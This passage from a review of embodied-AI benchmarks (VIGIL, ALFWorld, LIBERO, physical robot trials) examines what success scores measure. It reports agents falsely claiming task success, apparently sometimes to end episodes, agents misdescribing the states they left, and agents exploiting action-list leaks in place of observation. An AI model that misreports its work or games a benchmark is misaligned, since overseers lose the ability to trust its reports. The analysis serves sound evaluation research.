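*W* has to be interpreted differently in state verification tasks, where the agent sees an object such as a microwave and reports whether it is open or closed. The agent doesn't have to change anything, so *W* is 1 as long as the object's state is visible at the end. Most models score above 80% on *W* almost automatically, which makes *B* the more informative score. An unsupported commitment can occur even with *W* = 1, if the agent reports that a microwave is open when a closed one is in view.

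### Similar completion, different success

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, all older than the best models of late 2026. *W* ranged from 17.3% to 57.7% and *B* from 8.8% to 56.4%. The table shows six of the models. The last two columns come from the paper's episode counts.

| Model | *W* | *B* | No report, when the goal was met | Claimed success, when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1% | 53% |
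| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 4% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 50% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 42% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 30.7% | 26.4% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 6% | 87% |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same share of tasks, but their benchmark success differs by 19.7 points. InternVL often met the goal and then kept going, mostly by issuing more movement commands. On the clicking tasks, it clicked on the right object in 79% of episodes but got credit in 16%. When models correctly reported a completed task, they took only one or two steps on average to do it, so the step limit doesn't seem to explain the missing reports.

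The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-32B completed more tasks than the thinking version, which reasons at length before acting, but had fewer benchmark successes.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem to InternVL. It claimed success in 650 of the 748 episodes where it hadn't met the goal, and in 88% of those claims it had made no progress towards it. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the model misjudged the scene or reported success just to end the episode.

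VIGIL also tested whether getting stuck caused the bad reports by giving ten of the models two extra signals, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. Gemini's *W* rose by 13.9 points and its *B* by 13.0. InternVL bumped into things much less often, but its *B* rose by only 1.5 points, and it was about as likely as before to run out of steps without reporting. Claude's false reports fell by 23 points, but its *B* rose by less than one point. Getting stuck therefore explains some of the failures, but not InternVL's tendency to continue after it has completed the task.

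Some wrong reports may reflect the report format more than the model's judgment. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 94.4% on *W* and zero on *B* in state verification because it only reported "success" or "fail", never "open" or "closed", though it may still have identified the state correctly. The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. When Chen and colleagues removed two warnings against premature claims, *B* changed by at most 4.8 points in the 20 open-weight set-ups they tested.

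### What benchmark success doesn't penalise

The last column of the table shows that when Gemini had not met the goal, it reported success more than half the time. So although its *B* is only 1.3 points below its *W*, it does not reliably detect whether it has finished.

*B* does not capture this because a failed episode scores zero whether the agent honestly reports "fail" or falsely reports "success". A false claim lowers *B* only if it ends an episode that the agent might still have completed. Outside state verification, an agent could work until its second-to-last step, report "success" every time and get *B* equal to *W* without ever judging its own work.

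Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, rescoring the existing recordings as if every episode had ended with a report of "success". *B* rose for InternVL and the ordinary Qwen3-VL-32B and fell for the other eight models they examined. They interpret the drop in Claude's score as confirmation that its reports don't match the world. But the whole drop comes from state verification, where "success" is never an accepted answer. On the other seven kinds of task, the change would have raised Claude's successes from 154 to 160 and Gemini's from 451 to 458.

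Chen and colleagues say that the gap between *W* and *B* does not measure reliability by itself and should be read together with the rate of false reports. State verification is the best single test of judgment in VIGIL, because the agent has to name the correct one of two states, so guessing would be right half the time. Gemini got credit in 95% of the episodes that ended with the object in view, and Claude in 62%.

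### A later paper that reports only completion

In *EmbodiExp*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent written lessons from earlier episodes and tested it on two of VIGIL's harder kinds of task. Several of them had also worked on VIGIL. They say they report world completion rather than benchmark success. Completion rose from 79 of 250 episodes (31.6%) to 102 (40.8%).

This is a reasonable choice for a paper about carrying out tasks, but the result shows only that the agent left the world in the right state 23 more times, not how many more times it detected that the task was complete. A reader who compares the 40.8% with a *B* from the original paper would overrate the new agent.

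The difference could be large. In the original paper, the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 34 of these 250 episodes but reported only 17 of them correctly. If half of the completions in *EmbodiExp* also went unreported, the gain in *B* would be about 4.6 points instead of 9.2. The gain could also be bigger than 9.2, because the new method has the agent check the outcome of each subgoal, which might improve its reports. The old ratio is a poor guide because the two set-ups must differ in some important way: even without the lessons, the agent in *EmbodiExp* completed more than twice as many episodes as the same model had in VIGIL.

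### Side effects that a goal check misses

A predicate for the cup checks only the cup. If the robot breaks a glass on the way to the shelf but the cup stays where it belongs, all four rules can still label the episode a success.

One remedy is to check the objects that should not have changed. *LIBERO-Industry* reports two partial scores for moving parts into a tray. The first counts only the parts that the robot had to move, and the second also counts those already in place. If a robot adds two parts to a tray that already holds four but knocks one of the four out, it scores 2/2 on the first and 5/6 on the second.

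Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, make tidying up a condition of success. Their benchmark consists of 35 simulated science experiments, such as measuring a lens's focal length or the concentration of an acid. The agent operates a robot arm, reads the instruments through cameras and submits one result. To succeed, it must meet three requirements:

- The result is within a set tolerance.
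- The readings it cites really came from the instruments under the required conditions.
- Every part that the goal doesn't involve is back in its place.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, 41.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 25.7%. Restoring the bench was one of the weakest steps for these three agents. They did it in only 55% to 79% of the runs that met every other requirement. Without this requirement, their success rates on the measurement tasks would be roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times as high. Which rate to use depends on the claim. An agent that finds the correct concentration but leaves a beaker in the wrong place can measure acids, but it hasn't left the bench ready for the next person.

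The benchmark also has five tasks in which the agent builds or tunes something, such as a bridge or an electronic filter. In 43% of the submitted runs, the agent misdescribed the configuration it had left behind. The models tested are much newer than those in VIGIL, but they still often lose track of what they have done.

Gao and colleagues could check the bench because they knew in advance where everything belonged. Many preferences are harder to list. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected videos of behaviour that reaches the goal in a way people would object to. In these videos, a robot hands someone a pair of scissors points first, and another forces a cabinet door open, which may damage the hinge. A check of the final state could detect the scissors' orientation if someone thought to write it, but it would miss the forced door, which can end up in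 the same position as one opened gently.

The researchers asked GPT-4V, a vision-language model of the time, to point out anything undesirable in such videos. It identified 69% of the main problems that people had marked, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid. Many of the others described events that had not happened. When the researchers told the model which of the events it mentioned had occurred, the share of valid criticisms rose above 98%. Its errors therefore seem to have come mainly from misperceiving the videos, not from misjudging what people would find undesirable. Newer models probably perceive videos more accurately, but someone would still need to confirm that the event happened before failing an episode because of such a criticism.

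Even a confirmed event can be hard to judge. For example, nobody has defined how much force is too much when opening a cabinet door. For such cases, the paper suggests showing the model two videos and asking which robot opened the door more gently.

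## ALFWorld: high success without observation

An agent in ALFWorld learns whether a lamp is on by reading a sentence about it, whereas an agent in VIGIL has to look at the lamp. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned tasks from a simulated 3D household into text games. The agent types a command such as "open drawer 5" and gets a reply such as "The drawer 5 is open. In it, you see a candle 1."

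ALFWorld has six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere, examining it under a lamp, or cleaning it before putting it away. It has 3,553 training games, 140 test games in rooms that also appear in training ("seen") and 134 test games in new rooms ("unseen"). The game stores the state of the room as logical facts and checks the goal against them, so the success labels are exact and any problem lies in what readers infer from success.

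Success rates on ALFWorld are now very high. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), Feng, Xue and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method, GiGPO, to raise the success rate of the open language model Qwen2.5-7B from 14.8% to 90.8%. A newer method reached 96.9% in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

To clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, an agent seems to need to search for the bowl, notice it and react if the washing fails. A success rate near 90% therefore looks like evidence of all three abilities. In the original paper, an agent that acted without visual or textual feedback never succeeded, which supported the same interpretation.

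### A script that reads one fact at each stop

In November 2026, Chen and Chen tested this inference with a script, Patrol, which works in four steps:

1. It ranks the kinds of receptacle (cabinets, drawers, tables and so on) by how often they held the target object in the training games.
2. It goes to the first receptacle on its list and opens it if necessary.
3. It checks one fact, whether the target is there, and moves on if not.
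4. Once it finds the target, it takes it and runs a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as washing the object and putting it away.

In one unseen game, the script searched cabinets 6, 5 and 4 for a bowl, found one in cabinet 4 and finished the task in ten steps.

Patrol solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen games. The benchmark's own expert, a hand-coded program with privileged access to the game state, solved 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones. That expert also searches in the order of a table of usual locations, according to *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026). Beating it therefore doesn't show that Patrol searches cleverly. Patrol's perfect score on the unseen games matters more, because it shows that none of them requires anything Patrol lacks.

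Patrol doesn't check whether its actions worked, and it ignores every object except the target. Its search order comes from other rooms and never changes based on what it finds. In one of its two failures, a ladle lay on a dining table that ranked behind 27 cabinets in this order, and the script ran out of steps.

A scripted baseline like this tests what a benchmark requires. If a script without some ability solves every game, solving them is not evidence of that ability. The agent without feedback scored zero, which is compatible with this because Patrol does read one fact at each stop. ALFWorld requires a little observation, but much less than the task descriptions suggest.

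The frequency table works in new rooms because ALFWorld puts objects in similar places everywhere, so the script might fail on a benchmark with less regular rooms. Patrol's success doesn't show that trained agents work the same way.

### How the action list reveals the object

Even Patrol's one fact could come from the list of admissible actions instead of the observation. GiGPO and similar agents receive this list at each step, along with the task, their last two observations and actions, and the current observation. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the list contains exactly the actions whose preconditions hold. An agent can take a bowl from cabinet 4 only if the bowl is there and within reach, so the entry "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" shows where the bowl is.

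*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) prints a real prompt that shows the leak. The task is to look at a pillow under a desk lamp. The agent's last command had no effect, so its observation is only "Nothing happens." But the action list includes "take pencil 1 from shelf 1" and "take pencil 2 from shelf 1", and has no entry for taking a pillow. From the list alone, the agent can tell that it is at shelf 1, the shelf holds two pencils, and it should look for the pillow elsewhere.

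A second version of Patrol reads only this list and ignores the observations. It also solved every unseen game and 136 of the 140 seen ones.

Researchers had noticed such leaks before. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) gives the example of a text game that lists "unlock box" as a valid action and so reveals that a locked box exists. The paper also replaced all the text in 12 games with meaningless codes. Agents trained on the codes averaged 25% of the maximum score, against 21% for agents trained on the real text. Both groups of agents were trained and scored on the same games, so they could memorise which codes led to points.

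Shridhar and colleagues had tried giving agents a list of candidate commands, but dropped it because the agents overfitted and had no success when transferred to the 3D simulator. Feng and colleagues used a training prompt that again includes such a list.

### The LOOKOUT tests

To find out which input an agent uses, Chen and Chen built LOOKOUT, a set of tests that includes five changes to complete games:

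- Emptied observations: every observation in the prompt is blank, but the action list stays accurate.
- Decoy actions: at every receptacle, the list offers to take the target, whether or not it is there.
- Both of these changes together.
- Silent failures: each valid manipulation, such as taking or washing an object, has a 30% chance of changing nothing. The agent sees only "Nothing happens."
- Hints: the task names a receptacle as the target's location, truthfully or falsely.

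The table shows success on the unseen games for the two scripts and for GiGPO-7B, the strongest trained agent in the study. A dash means the study gives no result.

| Condition | Patrol, reading observations | Patrol, reading the list | GiGPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 100% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Emptied observations | – | – | 74.6% |
| Decoy actions | 100% | 18.7% | 83.6% |
| Both | – | – | 23.9% |
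| Silent failures | 33.6% | – | 87.3% |
| True hint | – | – | 99.3% |
| False hint | – | – | 64.9% |

GiGPO-7B solved three quarters of the games without a single observation, but it may still use observations when it has them. Emptying the observations lowered its success rate by 17 points and adding the decoys lowered it by 8, but doing both lowered it by 68. Evidently the agent can use either input in place of the other, and it fails in most games only when it can rely on neither.

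Other agents depend on the two inputs differently. The success rate of a smaller agent, trained with the older method GRPO, fell from 60.5% to 18.7% without observations but only to 49.3% with decoys. The standard success rate doesn't show this difference.

The silent failures expose Patrol's lack of checking. Cleaning a bowl and putting it away takes three manipulations, so a script that never retries gets through all three with probability

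0.7³ ≈ 0.34,

close to its 33.6% success rate over all the games. Adding one rule, to repeat any action that produces "Nothing happens.", restored Patrol to 100% at a cost of fewer than two extra steps per game.

GiGPO-7B repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games because it detected the failure later, when the next manipulation it needed was not admissible. This delay added 7.4 steps per game. The 50-step limit is generous enough to hide much of this weakness, which would matter more for a robot that had walked to the sink without the bowl.

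The results with false hints are harder to interpret. GiGPO-7B went to the named receptacle first in every game, which is a sensible response to a user's advice. But a wasted visit uses only a step or two, so an agent that noticed the mistake and resumed its search should lose few games. GiGPO-7B had a net loss of 36 of the 123 games it would otherwise have solved, which suggests that it often failed to recover after following the hint.

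### Editing one input at a time

A full game involves many decisions, so LOOKOUT also tests individual decisions. Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved and edited the agent's input so that the correct next action changed. For example, they added the target to an empty cabinet, removed it from a full one, or replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens." They made each edit to the observation alone, to the action list alone, or to both.

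The responsiveness to an edit is

*R* = *σ* × [π(*A* | *x*′) − π(*A* | *x*)],

where *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the edited one, and π(*A* | *x*) is the probability that the agent chooses action *A* given *x*. The sign *σ* is +1 if the edit should make *A* more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

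Suppose an agent sees a bowl in a cabinet and takes it in 7 of 8 sampled responses. After an edit removes the bowl from the observation, it still tries to take it in 3 of 8. Since the edit should make taking the bowl less likely,

*R* = −(3/8 − 7/8) = 0.5.

These counts are invented, but GiGPO-7B's average responsiveness to edits of the observation was also 0.50. Its average was 0.25 for edits of the list and 0.69 for edits of both. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GiGPO responded more to edits of the list (0.44) than to edits of the observation (0.24).

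The single edits don't fully predict the results in complete games. The smaller GiGPO agent responded more to the list than to the observations, yet emptying the observations lowered its success rate by 27 points, and decoys in the list lowered it by only 18. One likely reason is that the decoys spoil only the entries for taking the target, while emptying the observations removes all their content.

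GiGPO-7B's responsiveness was only 0.03 when "Nothing happens." replaced the report of a successful action, even with the action list edited to match. It usually continued as if the action had worked.

### Searching for a word

Rewording the task gives independent evidence of what these agents learn. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the instructions but left the games unchanged. GiGPO-7B's success rate fell from 95.8% to 61.8%, mostly because of synonyms, such as "novel" for an object that the game calls a book.

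The trained agents could usually interpret the synonyms. Given the full list of object names, the 7B models matched a synonym to the right name nearly 80% of the time. During the games, trained agents took a visible target in over 90% of cases when the task used its original name, but in only 20% to 56% when it used a synonym. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent which hasn't seen the whole room can't tell whether an exact match will turn up later. That difficulty is real, but it also means that much of the original success depended on the task and the game using the same word.

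### Unfamiliar games

Chen and Chen acknowledge that an agent may fail their tests because it never met games with blank observations, false list entries or random failures in training. These don't occur in ordinary ALFWorld. A similar objection applies to robot benchmarks with changed scenes, which the next section covers.

Other experiments show that superficial changes can hurt trained agents' performance. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) renamed the available actions and described what each one did, but left the tasks unchanged. Models fine-tuned on recorded episodes lost 14 to 24 points on ALFWorld, while the same models without that training changed by less than 4 points.

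The objection therefore weakens conclusions that rest on a drop in success. It helps explain the 23.9% with both inputs degraded and perhaps the losses from false hints. It could also explain the missing retries. In the standard game, repeating a command immediately after "Nothing happens." normally produces the same response, so training gives the agent no reason to retry. But this doesn't explain why the agent carried on as if the action had succeeded.

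However, the agent's unfamiliarity with blank observations can't explain its 74.6% success rate without observations. If blank observations confused the agent, that rate would be higher once it got used to them. The results for Patrol don't depend on any agent's training.

When Chen and Chen removed the action list entirely, every agent scored zero. The list supplies the game's vocabulary as well as the location of the target, and without it GiGPO-7B typed "coffee table 1" where the game accepts only "coffeetable 1". Chen and Chen therefore did not count this result as a failure of perception. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, found a similar effect in untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Without the list, its success fell from 11.48% to 0.02%, and 98% of its steps produced no executed action.

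### Six open models

The study tested only six models, all versions of Qwen2.5 with at most seven billion parameters, and two of them had no ALFWorld training. Each model played every game once. The 74.6% figure comes from one agent and could be quite different for a current frontier model.

Evidence from stronger models is suggestive, but it concerns missing task descriptions rather than missing observations. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told the models that they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still chose an action in 81.3% of its ALFWorld responses, and did so almost every time the situation suggested an obvious next step. The model was acting without a task while relying heavily on its surroundings, which is nearly the reverse of acting without observations.

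*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) reports a closer parallel in AppWorld, a benchmark of agents that operate apps. The documentation offered a command that would return the complete solution. Agents saw this documentation in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. So agents other than small ALFWorld agents also fail to act on what they observe, though how often this happens must depend on the model and the task.

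The small sample doesn't weaken the argument about the benchmark itself, because Patrol solves the unseen games regardless of how other models perform. A new agent's 97% would therefore be no better evidence of careful observation than GiGPO-7B's 91.8%.

### When using the list is harmless

An agent that controls a smart home through an app may always have an accurate menu of available actions. In that case, using the menu is good design, and Chen and Chen warn against dismissing such an agent on the basis of their tests. Its ALFWorld score can fairly measure how well it chooses from a menu.

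A household robot has no such menu unless another system creates one, and that system would have to find the bowl before it could offer "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4". The ALFWorld score therefore measures the agent together with a perfect detector, much like the EviCraft scores obtained with privileged tools.

Without the list, agents would have to guess the game's spelling. Listing every conceivable command is also impractical, since Shridhar and colleagues found that this could produce thousands of entries per step. A fixed glossary of object names and command forms might be a better compromise, because it would supply the vocabulary without revealing what is in the cabinet. *GTR* (2025) made a comparable change to the visual version of ALFWorld, removing the text descriptions so that agents could not use them in place of the image.

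### The proposed control experiment

Chen and Chen propose fine-tuning a control agent on perturbed games to test whether GiGPO-7B fails because it lacks perception or because it hasn't been exposed to such games. If the control agent learned to ignore decoys and retry failed actions, unfamiliarity would explain much of GiGPO-7B's failures. If the control agent still failed after ample training, the problem would more likely be how it uses its observations.

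The control agent would also need a test with changes it had not practised. Patrol went from 33.6% to 100% under silent failures with just one extra rule, and a trained agent could learn the same rule without becoming more observant in general.

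## LIBERO and physical robots: high simulation scores and household failures

ALFWorld keeps its objects in such regular places that a short script can find them. A simulated robot arm may have an even easier shortcut, which is to repeat a learned movement and hardly use its camera when an object such as a bowl always starts in nearly the same spot. LIBERO, the most widely used simulated suite for robot arms that follow written instructions, turned out to reward this shortcut.

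LIBERO's best-known tasks form four groups of ten. They include putting a black bowl on a plate, opening a drawer, and putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. A policy usually trains on recorded demonstrations of these tasks and then faces the same tasks with the objects slightly moved. Each goal is a list of conditions on the simulator's true state, such as "the mug is in the microwave" and "the microwave is closed". The success predicate multiplies them:

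*f*(*s*) = *g*₁(*s*) × *g*₂(*s*) × … × *g*ₖ(*s*),

where each *g* is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The episode counts as a success at the first step where *f*(*s*) = 1. Any-moment rules like this can pass a state that doesn't last, but the bigger problem was what people inferred from correct labels. A bowl on the plate doesn't show that the robot looked for the bowl.

### Moving the bowl

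In LIBERO-PRO (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Policies that had scored above 90% on the original LIBERO suite fell as low as 0%. Some still reached to grasp when an unrelated object had replaced the target, and their movements stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish.

LIBERO-Plus (2025), by Fei, Wang and colleagues, varied the layout, camera angle, lighting, background, image noise, instruction wording and the robot's starting pose. Modest changes to the camera angle or starting pose cut scores from 95% to below 30%.

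A lower score alone would not prove memorisation, because a policy may simply perform badly on unfamiliar views. The unchanged movements are better evidence, and so is a result in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) for π0.5, a leading policy that converts images and an instruction directly into movements. LIBERO-Long++, a harder variant of LIBERO, tests robots on the same steps in their original order and in a new one, such as moving the cream cheese before the soup instead of after it. π0.5 completed 83% of episodes in the original order and 0% in the new one.

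π0.5's average progress in the new order was also 0%. Progress counts only steps done in the requested sequence, so π0.5 almost never did the first requested step first. A policy that ignored the new instruction and kept the old order would get the same result.

### GPT-6 Astra on the altered tasks

Cai and colleagues used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to control robots on twelve benchmarks without retraining it. Where a benchmark had training demonstrations, the model used them before the test to prepare notes, reference images and helper programs, which it could consult but not change during the test. An episode that had not succeeded by the benchmark's usual step limit could continue from the same state up to ten times that limit.

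| Benchmark | Best published policy | GPT-6 Astra, usual limit | GPT-6 Astra, up to ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 50.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Long++ | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long (9 to 16 steps in a row) | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| RoboDojo (two-armed tasks) | 29.6% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| RoboLab (no demonstrations) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| BEHAVIOR (household jobs) | 14.8% | 37.0% | not run |

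Memorised movements can't explain the LIBERO-PRO score, because the notes for that test contained no coordinates or action sequences to replay, and the model didn't get object positions from the simulator. Within the usual limit, 14 of the 800 episodes failed, seven of them on a single variant of the microwave task. Another team's set-up had already reached 92.6% with the same model, so the result doesn't depend on one team's software.

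The test was still easier for GPT-6 Astra than for the policies that had failed it. Its notes were based on earlier exploration of the altered tasks, so it was prepared for the kinds of change it met. It also had plenty of time to move, since the usual limit on LIBERO-PRO was 10,000 steps or 100 decisions, whichever came first. Ten thousand steps are more than eight minutes of motion, while LIBERO-Long++ allows 30 to 40 seconds.

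The model scored 100% on LIBERO-Long++ while receiving feedback on the objects' poses, which is privileged information. Its 120 successes are therefore poor evidence that it can locate a mug by sight.

How a model controls the robot can matter as much as the model itself. On BEHAVIOR, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 1% of episodes when it had to specify joint angles, and in 37% when it could specify where the hands should go and software worked out the joint angles. Someone who tested only the joint-angle interface would have concluded that the model could do almost no housework.

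### Time, tokens and the tenfold limit

The extra steps helped most on RoboDojo, a suite for simulated and real robots (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *RoboDojo*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra often noticed a failed attempt and tried something else, but the usual step limit cut it off before it could recover. Recovering from mistakes is a real ability, and a policy that can only repeat a movement should gain much less.

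However, a step limit restricts the robot's movements, not the model's computing time. RoboDojo's usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, but GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing while the simulator was paused. On LIBERO-Long++, which it nearly solved within the usual limit, an episode still took 53 minutes and used about a million tokens. Cai and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $1 per million tokens.

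Harder tasks took far longer. In RoboDojo's simulated pen-holder task, all five episodes succeeded with the extended limit, but they averaged 4 hours 23 minutes and 55 million tokens, costing about $55. Putting away a laptop and headphones averaged nearly 19 hours and about $138 per episode, and none of the five succeeded. In one episode, the robot stored the laptop and hung up the headphones, but then pulled the headphones off their stand when it went back to adjust an earcup.

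Failed attempts also have milder consequences in simulation. A simulated robot that rams a socket can back off and try again, while a physical one may stop with a fault or break something. Even in simulation, though, more steps don't help once the damage is permanent. When a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid, the robot stood it up and resumed pouring, but it could no longer succeed.

### Eleven failed plugs

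Cai and colleagues then ran GPT-6 Astra on eight physical robots. It had no demonstrations, only information that people had written or that it had gathered by exploring the robot. Trials normally had a 60-minute limit, and a person judged the physical outcome.

| Task | Robot | Successes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks in a box | One Franka arm | 6 of 6 | 7–11 min |
| Put pens in a holder | Two Piper arms | 2 of 2 | 11–14 min |
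| Fold a garment | One Franka arm | 2 of 4 | 10–15 min |
| Insert a plug into a socket | Three different single arms | 0 of 11 | 7–37 min |
| Pick up a plush toy and drop it on the table | Unitree G1 humanoid | 2 of 3 | 75–88 min (successes only) |
| Navigate and search | Wheeled robot | 9 of 23 | 0.2–8.3 min |

The physical version of the pen task took minutes, so the four-hour figure doesn't indicate how fast a real robot works. The two versions differ too much to compare directly. For example, the simulated version let the model move a hand by at most 5 cm per request.

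All 14 reported trials with the two-armed Piper succeeded, across 12 tasks, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cai and colleagues describe the trials as demonstrations of what the model can do, and we can't treat 14 out of 14 as a success rate without knowing whether there were other attempts.

None of the plug trials ran out of time, and the causes of failure varied. On one Franka arm, the robot typically missed the insertion, pushed the plug against the socket and triggered a protective stop. On another, the model grasped the plug without checking whether that angle allowed insertion. On the PiPER arm, the cameras barely showed the pins or the socket, and two of the three trials ended in a collision fault.

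In simulation, the same model had plugged in a charger in all five RoboDojo episodes with the extended limit. It had first received ten demonstrations of that task and was using a different robot, so the switch to hardware isn't the only possible reason for the drop from 5 out of 5 to 0 out of 11. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat a simulated insertion score as evidence of how well a model can insert physical plugs.

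Eleven failures don't prove that the model can never do it. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of eleven failures would be

(1 − *p*)¹¹,

which is about 5% when *p* is 24%. The trials therefore rule out a reliable plug-inserter but not one that succeeds occasionally. The same reasoning applies to good results: a robot that succeeds only 22% of the time would still get two out of two about 5% of the time.

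Some of the successes depended on human-written scripts or a lenient definition of success. With a pair of dexterous hands, the model grasped a toy in 3 of 3 trials using human-written grasping scripts, but in 0 of 3 when it wrote its own. Another robot found a washing machine and pressed a button in both trials, which counted as success even though the wash didn't start either time. The researchers attribute this to the machine, which needed a second press soon after the first.

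The physical trials produced further evidence against memorisation. To put flowers in a vase, the model moved its free arm until that arm's camera had a view of the vase's mouth, then inserted the flowers with the other arm. Human demonstrators rarely do this, because they watch the scene with their own eyes instead of through the robot's cameras.

### A kitchen that doesn't wait

Cai and colleagues tested the model in a simulated flat they built, where time keeps passing while the model thinks instead of pausing. They gave it requests such as making breakfast, with no demonstrations. The model correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg set, and the egg charred. In another episode, the model left the refrigerator door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It also left a tap running,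 and the sink overflowed.

These are a few selected episodes, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they show what an ordinary success predicate can miss. The refrigerator was closed by the end of the episode, so a check of the final state would have found nothing wrong. BEHAVIOR's bacon task has a similar gap. Bacon counts as cooked once its temperature has passed a threshold, so burned bacon also counts, and the robot doesn't have to turn off the stove.

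Cai and colleagues propose a judge that follows the whole episode and applies deadlines, such as closing the refrigerator within a minute of opening it. The judge would also give less credit for breakfast served after the person has left. These rules are closer to what people want from a household robot, but they make scores depend on how fast the model's servers are that day. A benchmark that pauses the world while the model computes avoids this problem but doesn't measure speed.

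### Three newer tests

GPT-6 Astra already has successors, and three new benchmarks give a more recent picture. They score quite different things.

In AA-Robotics-Sim, a model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The model practises each of ten tasks five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Full success earns 100 points and partial progress earns less. The success conditions are fairly strict. For example, a dish must rest in the dishwasher rack with the robot's hands away from it, which rules out the common false positive where the robot is still holding the object.

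RoboColiseum covers 78 simulated tasks and combines scores for following instructions, spatial understanding, general manipulation and coping with disturbances. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described the benchmark's first comparison of general-purpose models in *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026).

In Robots' Last Exam, models must produce a finished piece of work, such as a latte, without step-by-step instructions. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each of 16 simulated workflows, and the evaluator checks the product, the stability of the result and any required intermediate steps.

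| Benchmark | Best result for a general-purpose model | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Robotics-Sim | GPT-6.2 Astra: 71.0 points | Dishwasher (5 dishes loaded in 90 episodes) and laundry (no items loaded) |
| RoboColiseum | Claude Opus 5.5: 76.28 points | Manipulation: 39 to 47 points, against 63 to 66 for specialised policies |
| Robots' Last Exam | 0 of 16 workflows with a robot body, for all nine models | The whole workflow |

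GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 71.0 includes partial credit. It succeeded fully in 61 of 100 episodes and earned the other ten points from partial credit in the remaining 39. It had a perfect score at fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor, so newer models can do at least some precise assembly in simulation, but this doesn't show whether they can insert a physical plug.

RoboColiseum qualifies the good results from LIBERO-PRO. When the organisers added dropped frames, lens obstructions and image noise, the score for following instructions fell by about 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 32 for GPT-6 Astra and 77 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which went from 95.5 to about 18. These models can find a bowl that someone has moved, but some of them still cope badly with a poor camera image. Passing one robustness test is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle other kinds of disturbance.

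The total score also doesn't show the weakness in manipulation. Claude Opus 5.5 came within about 1.3 points of the best specialised policy overall because it did well at following instructions and judging space. In one of the report's examples of manipulation, GPT-6 Astra picked up a phone charger but couldn't plug it in because it held the connector the wrong way round.

The zeros in Robots' Last Exam are harder to interpret. The organisers also ran the workflows without a robot body, letting the models control two floating grippers and a movable camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 this way, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1. Since the workflows were the same, the limits of the robot's joints and base must account for much of the difference. Before the test, a reference agent that could read the simulator's internal state completed every workflow. This shows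 that the robot version is possible, but only if the agent worked within the same joint limits.

Claude Opus 5.5 also did 48.75% of 80 separate subtasks, far more than its two complete workflows would suggest. 新浪科技 attributes the gap to small errors, such as badly pressed coffee grounds, that spoil later steps. But even without such errors, a large gap is to be expected. With an average of five subtasks per workflow and independent outcomes, the chance of completing all five would be

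0.4875⁵ ≈ 2.8%,

or about 0.4 workflows out of 16. The model actually did better than that, perhaps because its successes clustered in the easier workflows. The gap is real and matters to anyone who wants a latte, but it isn't evidence that errors build up from one step to the next.

### Do simulated scores predict physical ones?

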